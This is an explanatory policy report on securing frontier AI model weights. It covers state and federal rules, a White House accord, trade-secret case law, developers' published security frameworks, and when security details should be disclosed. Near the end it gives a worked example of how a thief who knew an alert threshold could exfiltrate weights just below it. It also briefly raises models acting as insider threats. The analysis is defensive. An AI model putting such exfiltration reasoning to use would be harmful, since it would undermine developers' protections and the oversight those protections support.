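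California's law counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for later use, the developer would probably have no duty under this law to tell the state. A signatory of the EU's Code would have to report the same theft within days. California's rule therefore gives officials little chance to warn others or prepare before the harm occurs.

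SB 53 does not require security audits, but it protects some employees who report problems. A developer cannot use a contract or policy to stop staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical incidents from telling the attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the law. A security engineer who knew about the 40 servers might be protected. This helps uncover false claims without routine inspections, but only if an employee notices the problem and is willing to risk reporting it.

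### How much the penalties matter

Only California's attorney general can seek these penalties, and each violation costs a large developer at most $1 million. In the worked example based on the Gordon–Loeb model, raising security to the best level for everyone would leave the firm $209 million worse off, so a single $1 million fine would give it almost no incentive to do so.

An EU fine could justify the extra spending. For a firm with $10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be $300 million, so the spending would be worthwhile if the firm thought it otherwise had more than about a 70% chance of paying the full fine. That is a high probability, given that the regulator is new and would have to prove that the company's security was not "adequate". A lawsuit or recall would also be expensive and embarrassing.

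### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks but does not set a particular level of security. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

According to the governor's announcement, New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports. This could give New York more expertise than a state that mainly waits for incidents, but the office has not begun this work. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

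The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, which negotiations over the final text cut to a tenth. State officials could also have asked to see a developer's safety and security protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, much as the AI Office can in Europe.

### Executive Order 14409 reviews models, not their developers' defences

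President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity mainly concerns what a model can do to other people's computers. Developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), but the government gains no power to approve or block a release. Nothing made public about the order requires developers to protect the weights of those models.

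Keeping the threshold for review classified is defensible, since publishing a precise one could show adversaries which hacking abilities US agencies worry about. But a classified threshold would be hard to use in a public minimum standard. Customers would not know which developers the standard covered, and a smaller company could not plan for when its models would reach the threshold.

The order could still help developers defend themselves. The accounting firm EY notes that the order directs the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse that finds and validates software vulnerabilities and coordinates patches. The clearinghouse might help fix flaws in third-party software, like those that Cathedral's agents exploited, for every customer at once.

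Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI called the order an important step. They had little reason to object, because participation was voluntary. A developer that participates lets the government examine one of its most valuable secrets, an unreleased model. Agencies that only send the model questions learn what it can do, but giving them a copy of the weights would create another place from which someone could steal the weights.

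### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord on internal controls and audits. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described several layers of checking, in which companies review their own risks, outside auditors and evaluators examine them, and boards independently review the auditors' reports. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

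The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed on with the companies. According to Stan's list, by December 31 each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

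The word "internal" in "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own, so there could be six different minimums. A company could set its minimum at whatever it already does. Despite the similar wording, these may not be the minimum standard that security researchers have asked for. The published commitments do not include making the standards public, though the roadmaps may show which subjects they cover.

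It is also uncertain how much the standards will cover the theft of weights. The roadmaps will include cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. "Cybersecurity" could mean protecting a company's own systems or preventing its models from hacking other people's. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions protections against "unintended system access", which is also ambiguous. After the Hugging Face break-in, the companies may have meant mainly access by their own agents.

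Whether the audit reports offer real evidence about security depends on what the auditors may examine, which the companies have not publicly settled. The reports go to each company's board, so outsiders may learn only that an audit took place. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026) advises directors to oversee AI more actively. Directors can demand more detail than any outsider, but they owe their duties to the company, which bears only part of the harm from a stolen model.

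The pledges are voluntary and carry no penalty, but state law could make some of them enforceable. If a signatory wrote its new standards into the framework that California requires, it would have to comply with them or risk a fine. A company could avoid this by leaving the standards out of its framework. US consumer-protection law also prohibits deceptive claims, so a company that publicly announced a standard and then ignored it might face a case from the Federal Trade Commission or a state.

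### What Congress has done

Congress has not passed a law that sets security requirements for frontier developers. One of the more demanding proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, provide material that could include code, training data and weights. This would give the government far more access to trade secrets than the EU's Code does, so the department's own security would matter as much as the developers'. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

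A federal law could also replace the state rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it allows the state to accept equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting its own standard, US developers would lose their only binding duty to describe how they secure their weights, and the EU's rules would apply only to those that offer their models in the EU.

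## When does trade secret law limit what a government can demand or publish?

Most of the limits US law sets on demanding or publishing trade secrets apply to publication. A developer still has its secret if a regulator reads its security plan and keeps it confidential, but publishing the plan destroys the secret, and the developer can't stop rivals from using what they read. Legislatures therefore have much more freedom to require confidential reports, although inspectors may need a warrant to enter a firm's premises without its consent.

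A regulator could also use one firm's secret to help another without publishing it. For example, an agency might learn from one developer's plan about a cheap way to limit how fast weights can leave a data centre, then tell the developer's rivals to adopt it. The developer would lose its advantage even though the method had not been made public.

### How wide the definition is

Almost any commercially valuable secret could qualify as a trade secret, but specific information is easier to defend than general information. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a competitor can copy a recipe or a manufacturing instruction directly but learns little from a general description. This difference matters for the documents a security regulator might want.

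A list of a developer's controls is probably not a trade secret if it contains only familiar items, such as physical security keys and two-person approval. RAND and the EU have published similar lists. An unusual method on the list could be a trade secret on its own, and the developer could redact it.

A firm has a much stronger trade secret claim over a network diagram, because the diagram may show how the firm connects tens of thousands of chips, which a rival could imitate.

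It is less clear whether a penetration test report, which describes how hired hackers tried to break in, is a trade secret. An attacker would value it highly, but a rival can't build a better model by learning that a server had a weak password. The firm could argue that criminals also get economic value from the report, though courts usually ask what competitors would gain. Security is a more natural reason than trade secrecy for withholding it.

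The size of a training run could be a trade secret if it reveals the firm's spending or strategy and outsiders cannot already estimate it. Part of this information may already be public. A developer that publishes a framework because California's SB 53 requires it has revealed that it has at least started a run above 10²⁶ operations.

The fact that a firm failed an audit is probably not a trade secret. Publishing it could drive away customers, but they would leave because they had learned about poor security, not because a rival had copied anything. Security concerns could still justify delaying publication, and the auditor's explanation of the failure may contain trade secrets.

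### Pesticide data and the promise of secrecy

The leading case on publication is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this data and use it to assess other companies' applications. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires.

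The Court agreed that a trade secret is property if state law recognises it as such. It then asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning a well-founded expectation that the company relied on when it invested. The answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law then provided | Would publication be a taking? |
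|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of secrecy in the pesticide law | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | A promise not to publish data that Monsanto had marked as trade secrets, if the agency agreed that they were | Yes, unless Monsanto received fair compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | Notice that the agency could publish most health and safety data | No |

Monsanto knew the terms and kept submitting data after 1978 because it wanted the registrations. The Court found that such a voluntary exchange "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

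Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. A general criminal law already prohibited officials from releasing trade secrets without authority, and she thought this gave Monsanto at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 promise did. She also distinguished publication from use inside the agency, which might help Monsanto's American competitors but would not change the company's position in foreign markets.

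The Court found nothing unconstitutional in the provisions and set aside a lower court's order that had blocked them. Hattingh's 2025 description of the Court as striking down part of the law is therefore incorrect. The agency could publish even the data it had promised to protect, but because of that promise, Monsanto could then sue the federal government for compensation.

The lower court thought publication served no purpose because the public needed to know only whether the agency had registered a pesticide. The U.S. Supreme Court left that judgment to Congress, but observed that publication lets outsiders check the agency's decisions. The same disagreement would arise if a security regulator published only that a developer had passed.

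### An expectation without a promise

Tobacco companies won stronger protection from a federal appeals court, the First Circuit, in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required them to give the state a list of the additives in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, and they sued before submitting any lists.

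The names of all additives used in tobacco products were already public, but the combination in each brand was not. Companies had worked out the chemical composition of each other's brands but could not turn it into a recipe. An ordered list of ingredients would have made doing so much easier. A fact about AI security can also seem harmless until a rival combines it with another, as with the data cap and the theft time in the earlier SL4 example.

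Judge Juan Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, weighed three factors:

- **Economic harm.** The loss was potentially enormous, because brands such as Marlboro were worth billions of dollars.
- **The companies' expectations.** Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets, and no other government published complete ingredient lists for each brand. A 1919 Supreme Court decision had allowed states to demand "fair information" about products, but Torruella thought this could mean less than a full list. The companies therefore had some reason to expect secrecy.
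- **The character of the government's action.** The law would completely destroy the secrets, yet the state only had to find that publication "could" improve public health.

The third factor decided the case, and Torruella wrote that the other two might not have been enough. The companies had never challenged similar laws in Texas and Minnesota. Texas required similar lists but kept trade secrets confidential, while Minnesota required the companies to report only certain substances, such as arsenic and lead, and made those reports public. The First Circuit found no evidence that combining these approaches would fail to meet Massachusetts's aims.

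The decision is a weaker precedent than its result suggests. An earlier panel of the same court had upheld the law, and the three judges who reheard the case split three ways, as Holland & Knight (2004) describe. Torruella and Judge Bruce Selya agreed that the law was unconstitutional, but Selya thought a reasonable expectation of secrecy was enough to settle the matter. Judge Kermit Lipez accepted Torruella's three-factor test but dissented from the result. The decision also binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states, so courts in California and New York can reject its reasoning.

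Massachusetts had argued that the companies, like Monsanto, were getting permission to sell their products in exchange for their secrets. Torruella replied that selling a legal product is not a special benefit from the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court took a similar view of selling farm produce, and distinguished raisins from Monsanto's products because raisins "are not dangerous pesticides". A state that made disclosure a condition of selling frontier models would presumably compare the models to pesticides, while developers would say they are ordinary software.

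The remedy in the tobacco case is also open to question. The court blocked the law, although the Fifth Amendment requires only compensation. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court wrote that courts should not ordinarily stop a government from acting if the owner can get compensation afterwards. Even so, a state might hesitate to publish a secret if doing so could cost it billions in compensation.

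### Writing a security rule with these cases in mind

Before any developer submits anything, a government that sets a minimum security standard should decide what it will publish. If the law states those terms in advance, a developer that chooses to take part in exchange for a licence or another real benefit will struggle to claim that it expected secrecy.

An agency that promises developers full confidentiality may get franker reports, but if it later decides that customers need to see failed audits, it may have to pay developers for publishing those it has already received. The agency could avoid this by making a narrower promise, such as keeping plans and evidence confidential but reserving the right to publish each audit's verdict after 90 days.

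If the agency wants to publish more than a pass-or-fail result, publishing answers to specific questions is safer. It could report whether each developer keeps its decryption keys on separate hardware, much as Minnesota reports which tobacco products contain arsenic. Before publishing a longer extract, the agency could be required to find that identifiable people need it to avoid harm, which is a stricter test than whether publication "could" help.

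The hardest cases would involve secrets that a developer created before the law existed. Under Torruella's reasoning, the developer could rely on a general tradition of protecting trade secrets. The Monsanto majority thought that a company in an industry of "great public concern and significant government regulation" should expect the rules to change. Frontier AI has attracted much public concern but had little regulation until recently, so the government could cite the concern and the developer could cite the lack of regulation.

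### What stops an agency from releasing the information?

The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn in their work, unless the law authorises it. The Act also covers official decisions to disclose, so an agency head can't avoid it by ordering a release. But the U.S. Supreme Court found in the Monsanto case that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality, partly because it penalises only unauthorised disclosure and Congress can authorise further disclosures.

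The Act does not cover state employees, and state laws vary. At the time of the tobacco case, Massachusetts's public records law protected trade secrets only if a firm had submitted them voluntarily and the state had promised to keep them confidential, so anything a firm was legally required to submit was open to the public. A state that wants frank security reports would need to explicitly exempt them from disclosure, as California has done for incident reports.

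Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records, but Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. For decades, when a firm had been compelled to submit information, courts generally required proof that releasing it would probably cause the firm substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case in which a newspaper had asked how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The Court did not decide whether that promise is necessary.

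Exemption 4 protects more than trade secret law does. It would probably cover a penetration test report or failed audit even if neither is a trade secret. Since 2016, agencies withholding information have also had to reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, but this requirement is easier to meet than the old test. When Exemption 4 applies, the Trade Secrets Act usually prohibits release as well, so an agency that gave developers a broad assurance of confidentiality might be unable to publish audit results. A statute requiring publication would solve this problem.

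The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret in much the same way as US law. It mainly allows firms to sue people who steal or misuse their secrets. It leaves in place laws that require firms, in the public interest, to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities, and laws that let authorities publish what firms have submitted. The directive would not by itself stop the EU from publishing developers' security plans, so the main obstacle to publication is the AI Act's confidentiality rule.

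A 2001 regulation allows EU institutions, such as the European Commission, to refuse requests for documents in order to protect a firm's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such public-interest test.

### xAI's challenge to California

Courts are now applying these principles to an AI developer. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources of the data, the number of data points and any cleaning the developer did. The law covers models released since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

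xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and published a limited summary of its own the next day. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company made three constitutional claims: that California was taking its property, that it was compelling speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague.

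On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any of its own precisely enough. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter to competition, but had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

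The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it, but the company had to show that it was likely to win. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products, and governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech.

xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the company told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California's lawyers replied that it still had not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains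 in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether it is constitutional.

Bernal's ruling suggests that a developer challenging a security rule would have to identify its secret and explain how publication would reveal it. Simply calling its security proprietary would not be enough. The developer could strengthen its case by showing a judge the relevant page under seal, which would keep it from rivals and the public.

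Hattingh expects SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer from this kind of challenge because they exempt trade secrets and concern risks to many lives. This is persuasive for the property claim, but free speech may be a bigger problem for security disclosures than for training data. Bernal relied on the summaries' usefulness to people choosing a product. Many people a stolen model might harm are not the developer's customers, and customers may not care how well the developer guards its weights. A court could therefore decide that a security summary is not commercial speech and apply a much stricter test. Bernal distinguished public disclosure from reporting to a government, so this argument would probably be weaker against a requirement to report confidentially.

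### Redactions that nobody checks

Letting developers redact their trade secrets avoids most of these constitutional problems, but it allows them to decide what the public may read. In 2025 Hattingh examined draft transparency bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York and found that an honest developer might redact something important. For example, if a developer invented an efficient way to test a model for danger, and rivals could copy it once they knew the basic idea, the developer might redact the entire procedure. Readers could not then judge whether the test was any good.

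A less honest developer might claim trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing passage. Hattingh proposed two remedies:

1. **A public-interest exception.** Trade secrecy would give way when the public needs the information to understand catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Redactions for security reasons would stand.
2. **A procedure for contesting redactions.** The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the state attorney general. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish the revised document.

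SB 53, as enacted, includes neither remedy. It permits only "necessary" redactions, so an unjustified one breaks the law, but the state can penalize only the ones it discovers. If a developer sees a one-in-twenty chance that officials will discover an unjustified redaction and impose the maximum $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $50,000. Hiding a serious weakness could easily be worth more than that to the developer. Hattingh's criticism still applies in California.

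Hattingh noted in January 2026 that New York's law also exempts trade secrets. The Illinois and Michigan bills would have required an outside auditor to check redactions each year. Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the expertise or interest to decide difficult trade secret claims.

Hattingh also worries that these exemptions will lead developers to expect secrecy, which would make stricter laws harder to pass later. The Monsanto case suggests that this danger is limited, because the company had no claim over data it submitted after Congress replaced an explicit promise of secrecy with a power to publish. The danger is greater if courts follow the tobacco decision, which let companies rely on a long tradition of protection.

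xAI's lawsuit indicates how developers might respond to Hattingh's proposals. Besides arguing that partial disclosures help rivals, the company says it invested in its methods with no reason to think it would have to reveal them. It also argues that the public would find the details largely unintelligible and uninteresting. Not every developer objects so strongly to disclosure, since Anthropic and OpenAI published training-data summaries under AB 2013 without suing.

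The claim about public interest is weak, because researchers and journalists can interpret technical details for everyone else. Developers have a better argument that a state can't undo the mistaken publication of a secret, whereas it can later correct a redaction it wrongly accepted. Sending every redacted passage to several states would also give thieves more places to steal it from.

The state could reduce both risks by giving developers notice before publishing and, if they sue, waiting for a court to rule. Massachusetts's tobacco regulations gave companies 60 days' notice and allowed them to suspend publication by suing. Officials could also read disputed passages on the developer's own systems, as the EU's AI Office might.

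For cybersecurity plans, the contest procedure would probably achieve more than the public-interest exception. Much of what a developer wants to hide in such a plan could help an attacker, and the exception would not apply to security redactions. A developer that lost an argument about trade secrecy could relabel the same passage as a security risk. The attorney general would therefore need the power to review security redactions too, with help from someone who can tell whether the redacted text would help an attacker.

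## How much do developers already publish about their security, and does it help attackers?

An official deciding whether a redacted passage would help an attacker can start with what developers publish voluntarily. Most leading firms have a framework for managing severe risks. Anthropic released the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by December 2025, eleven of which covered the security of model weights. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but the firms still decide how much detail to include.

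### What five developers publish

The table compares Anthropic's 2026 documents with the frameworks that the other four companies published in 2025.

| Developer | Attackers it plans to stop | Controls | Outcome | Audit results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers; it also lists those it does not plan to stop | Ten, with a short description of each | Protections at least as rigorous as today's | None, though it names its certifications |
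| OpenAI | Not specified | Detailed for models of "High" capability, but not for the more dangerous "Critical" ones | No stated threshold for sufficient security | None, though it requires independent audits for "High" models |
| Google | Those in RAND's security levels | Few | A recommended RAND level for each dangerous capability | None |
| Meta | Not specified | Few | Stricter access as risk rises, down to "a small number of experts" | None |
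| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | None | "Appropriate information security standards" | None |

Meta sets fairly clear security goals but hardly describes how it will reach them, while OpenAI describes its methods without stating how much security is enough. In either case, a reader can't judge whether the controls would achieve the goal. Google defines its goals using RAND's published security levels, but in the February 2025 version of its framework, it explained that it meant RAND's security principles, not the specific measures. Readers can therefore tell from the levels which attackers Google has in mind, but not which measures it has installed.

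### Anthropic's ASL-3 report

Anthropic has described its security in more detail than most developers. In October 2024 it listed the controls it planned for its ASL-3 standard, including decoy files that look like model weights and regular sweeps for hidden listening devices (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 it published its report on activating those protections.

In that report, Anthropic disclosed that it had begun to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold model weights. The company called this control experimental and its own version preliminary, and expected to tighten the limits over time. As a side benefit, introducing the limits made staff work out which data was leaving and why.

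Anthropic has disclosed that its employees' devices run only approved programs. Some changes to the code that guards the weights need extra reviews, and every change needs a cryptographic signature. Claude helps to review routine changes, which may concern readers who worry about models as insider threats. Anthropic also disclosed that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

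Anthropic did not publish the actual data limit, the number of people who could obtain access to the weights, or a list of the exceptions to its controls. It described most of its more than 100 new controls only in summary, if at all. It also did not reveal the important improvements that outside auditors had suggested to an early design.

Anthropic also narrowed the standard that month. Its policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. The standard therefore no longer promised to stop theft by an engineer who handles the weights as part of the job, although controls such as two-person approval still applied to that engineer. Outsiders could notice the change because Anthropic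 publishes which attackers the standard covers and a log of changes to the policy. A similar change would be much harder to notice at a company that promises only "appropriate" security.

### What replaced the ASL-3 commitment

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. The company also turned RAND's SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, but did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Supporters of a mandatory standard want to solve the same competitive problem.

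Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, but no longer to a particular result. In its October roadmap, Anthropic "hope[s] and expect[s]" to remain highly protected against most attackers but says it can't guarantee how well its defences will work in future. It has also dropped its lists of required controls, which it called "overly rigid" in its February 2026 risk report. Outsiders can't easily check whether its protections are at least as rigorous as before, because much of the baseline is secret.

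In exchange, Anthropic now publishes more often, with a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of goals on which it grades itself. The February report lists ten controls, including requirements that accounts with special privileges on its cloud systems log in again every hour and that sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations even if the login is valid.

The policy requires Anthropic to mark each redaction in its risk reports and to try to give a brief reason, which is more than the EU's Code requires for published summaries. In February, a footnote showed that the company had removed information about two-person approval, citing public safety as the reason. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report again lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Attackers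 therefore learn that some controls have limits but not which ones, and customers and researchers learn no more than that.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not stop the most capable states, and says no other frontier developer could either. Publishing this probably helps those states little, because an intelligence service would not assume that a private company could keep it out.

The roadmap also reveals delays. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the company moved the deadline for planning an isolated-network prototype from May to September 2026 to work on more basic security first. In October it reported that it had broadly met the goal but had not concentrated on the physical security measures originally included. A spy could infer that Anthropic's most isolated systems were still under development, but without the published deadline the public would not have known about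 the delay.

### How specific are the promises?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated all twelve companies' frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers first scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two others reviewed the scores.

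Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so firms could improve a good deal by copying one another.

Scores for describing security measures varied more widely. Amazon came first with 74% because it devoted nearly three pages to its measures, naming its encryption standard and the certification of its key-management service. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI zero. The companies ranked quite differently on security goals, where Google and Meta each scored 75% and OpenAI scored 10%.

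The companies gave less evidence that the measures would work. Amazon scored 50% for this because it uses formal methods (mathematical proof) to verify some of its controls, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outside verification, and each scored 25%.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate, or tell whether it has kept its commitments. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". A developer that "may consider" an outside audit can decide against one without breaking its commitment.

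The scores measure what companies promised in one kind of document, not how secure they are. Anthropic lost marks because its policy described ASL-3 security only in general terms, although its separate May 2025 report named specific controls. Stelling and colleagues excluded such reports because they may describe what a firm did once without committing it to continue. A company with strong defences and a short framework would also score badly. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third overall and first for security goals. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score.

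### What voluntary publication can show

These examples show that firms can release some security details with drawbacks they are willing to accept, which weakens any claim that a developer must keep its whole list of controls secret. If Anthropic can announce that two people must approve access to its weights, a rival would need a specific reason to hide the same fact.

But these disclosures don't show that firms could safely publish everything else, because firms choose what to disclose and probably choose details that are harmless or flattering. Amazon also sells cloud services, so describing its encryption is partly advertising. A company with an embarrassing weakness has a reason to hide it, and none of the five developers in the table publishes its audit findings.

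No one has publicly blamed a developer's published list of controls for any of the recent intrusions. This is only weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe, because an attacker who found one useful would have no reason to say so.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured a full description of how it worked. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should need to be secret.

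Modern encryption follows this principle. Anyone can read the design of AES-256, the cipher that the Frontier Model Forum recommends for stored weights. To read the weights, a thief would still need the right key out of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. If the key leaks, the firm can replace it and re-encrypt the weights. Publishing the design also lets cryptographers look for flaws before criminals exploit them.

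A company is harder to protect in this way than a cipher. Its secrets include employees' habits, the age of its software and the route a delivery driver takes through the building, and it can't replace all of these quickly. Outsiders can test a published cipher on their own computers, but they need a company's permission to test its defences legally. Publishing security details therefore helps a company's attackers more than publishing a cipher helps the cipher's attackers, and it brings the company less free advice.

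Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful for designing defences. Former employees, suppliers and builders know how a firm protects its weights, so the firm should assume that an attacker will eventually know too. Two-person approval still works when everyone knows the rule, because it still requires a second person, whereas a server whose only protection is an unpublished address is unprotected once an attacker learns the address. But the principle doesn't require a firm to publish its designs, so the firm can prepare for a leak while still trying to prevent one.

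### Swire's model

In 2004, the law professor Peter Swire proposed a more direct test, which compares how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Swire wanted to reconcile two common beliefs, that secrecy is a poor basis for security and that "loose lips sink ships".

Owners should publish information that helps defenders a lot and attackers very little. Swire's example is open-source software, whose users can find and fix its flaws. Owners should keep information secret if it mainly helps attackers, as a military plan does. If information would greatly help both, they should share it only with people who can act on it. Information that would help neither very much is rarely worth the effort of keeping secret.

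Swire also argued that a secret defence works best against a first attack and loses value as attackers try more often, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing where an alarm is, and nobody notices the failed attempts. Ten attempts have about a 10% chance of finding it, but 500 have more than a 99% chance. Attackers can make those 500 attempts on their own copies of widely sold software. On a developer's internal network, they may get only a few before someone notices them. Secrecy therefore protects the network for longer, though cheap AI agents like Cathedral's could shorten that time by making many more attempts.

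To apply the model, one must judge who the defenders are. For AI security, they include other developers, which could copy a good control, and customers and regulators, who could press a careless firm to improve. A developer that counted only its own security team as defenders would keep too much secret. In 2006, Swire extended the model to include competitive reasons for secrecy, which can lead a firm to hide information even when disclosing it would improve security.

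### Four kinds of security detail

The table applies both tests to four items that a minimum standard might require developers to disclose.

| Item | Does the defence still work if attackers know it? | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of controls | Usually | Low | High | Everyone |
| Alert thresholds | Often not | High | Low | Security staff and assessors |
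| Network layout | It should, but may not | High | Low | Staff who need it and assessors |
| Unfixed flaw | No | High | High for people who can fix it | Those people first, then everyone once it is fixed |

Attackers can learn something from a published list of controls. If a developer announces that its laptops run only approved software, a criminal may decide to target its cloud accounts instead. But most competent attackers would expect such a control, and other developers and customers can learn from the list too. It can even be worth disclosing that some weight files are decoys, as long as the developer hides which ones, because a thief then has to doubt all of them. Exceptions to the controls are much more sensitive than the controls, so it is reasonable for Anthropic to publish the controls and redact the exceptions. Someone outside the company still needs to check the redactions,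 because Anthropic could use them to hide how weak a control is.

A thief who knows a system's **alert threshold** can avoid triggering it. Suppose an alarm sounds when more than 50 gigabytes leave a system in an hour. A thief who knows this could copy a two-terabyte model at 49 gigabytes an hour and finish in less than two days. A cautious thief who didn't know the threshold might copy only one gigabyte an hour, which would take 83 days and give the firm far longer to notice. Other developers would gain little from knowing the threshold because their normal traffic is different.

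A threshold is a little like a key, since the firm can change it quickly or vary it at random. A better design would follow Kerckhoffs by adding a hard cap on outgoing data, low enough to stop a thief who knows it. The firm could publish the cap without making theft much easier, although a rival might use it to estimate the model's size. Anthropic's one-hour login limit is similarly safe to publish, because an intruder who knows it still has only an hour.

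**A network layout** is slow and expensive to change, so a leak does lasting damage. Even partial knowledge can help an outsider, as when the Discord group reportedly guessed where to find Mythos Preview. An intruder who spends months inside a network can map much of it, so secrecy offers less protection against the most patient attackers. The layout may also be a trade secret. A public statement that the weights are on a separate network gives customers most of what they need, if an assessor has checked the statement against the full diagram.

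If an AI developer finds an unfixed flaw in software that several companies use, it should tell the supplier first, so that the supplier can prepare a fix for everyone. If the flaw is in the developer's own systems, few outsiders can help, but an assessor or regulator may need to know how serious it is. Once the flaw is fixed, publishing a description helps other firms avoid the same mistake and is of little use to anyone attacking the firm that had it.

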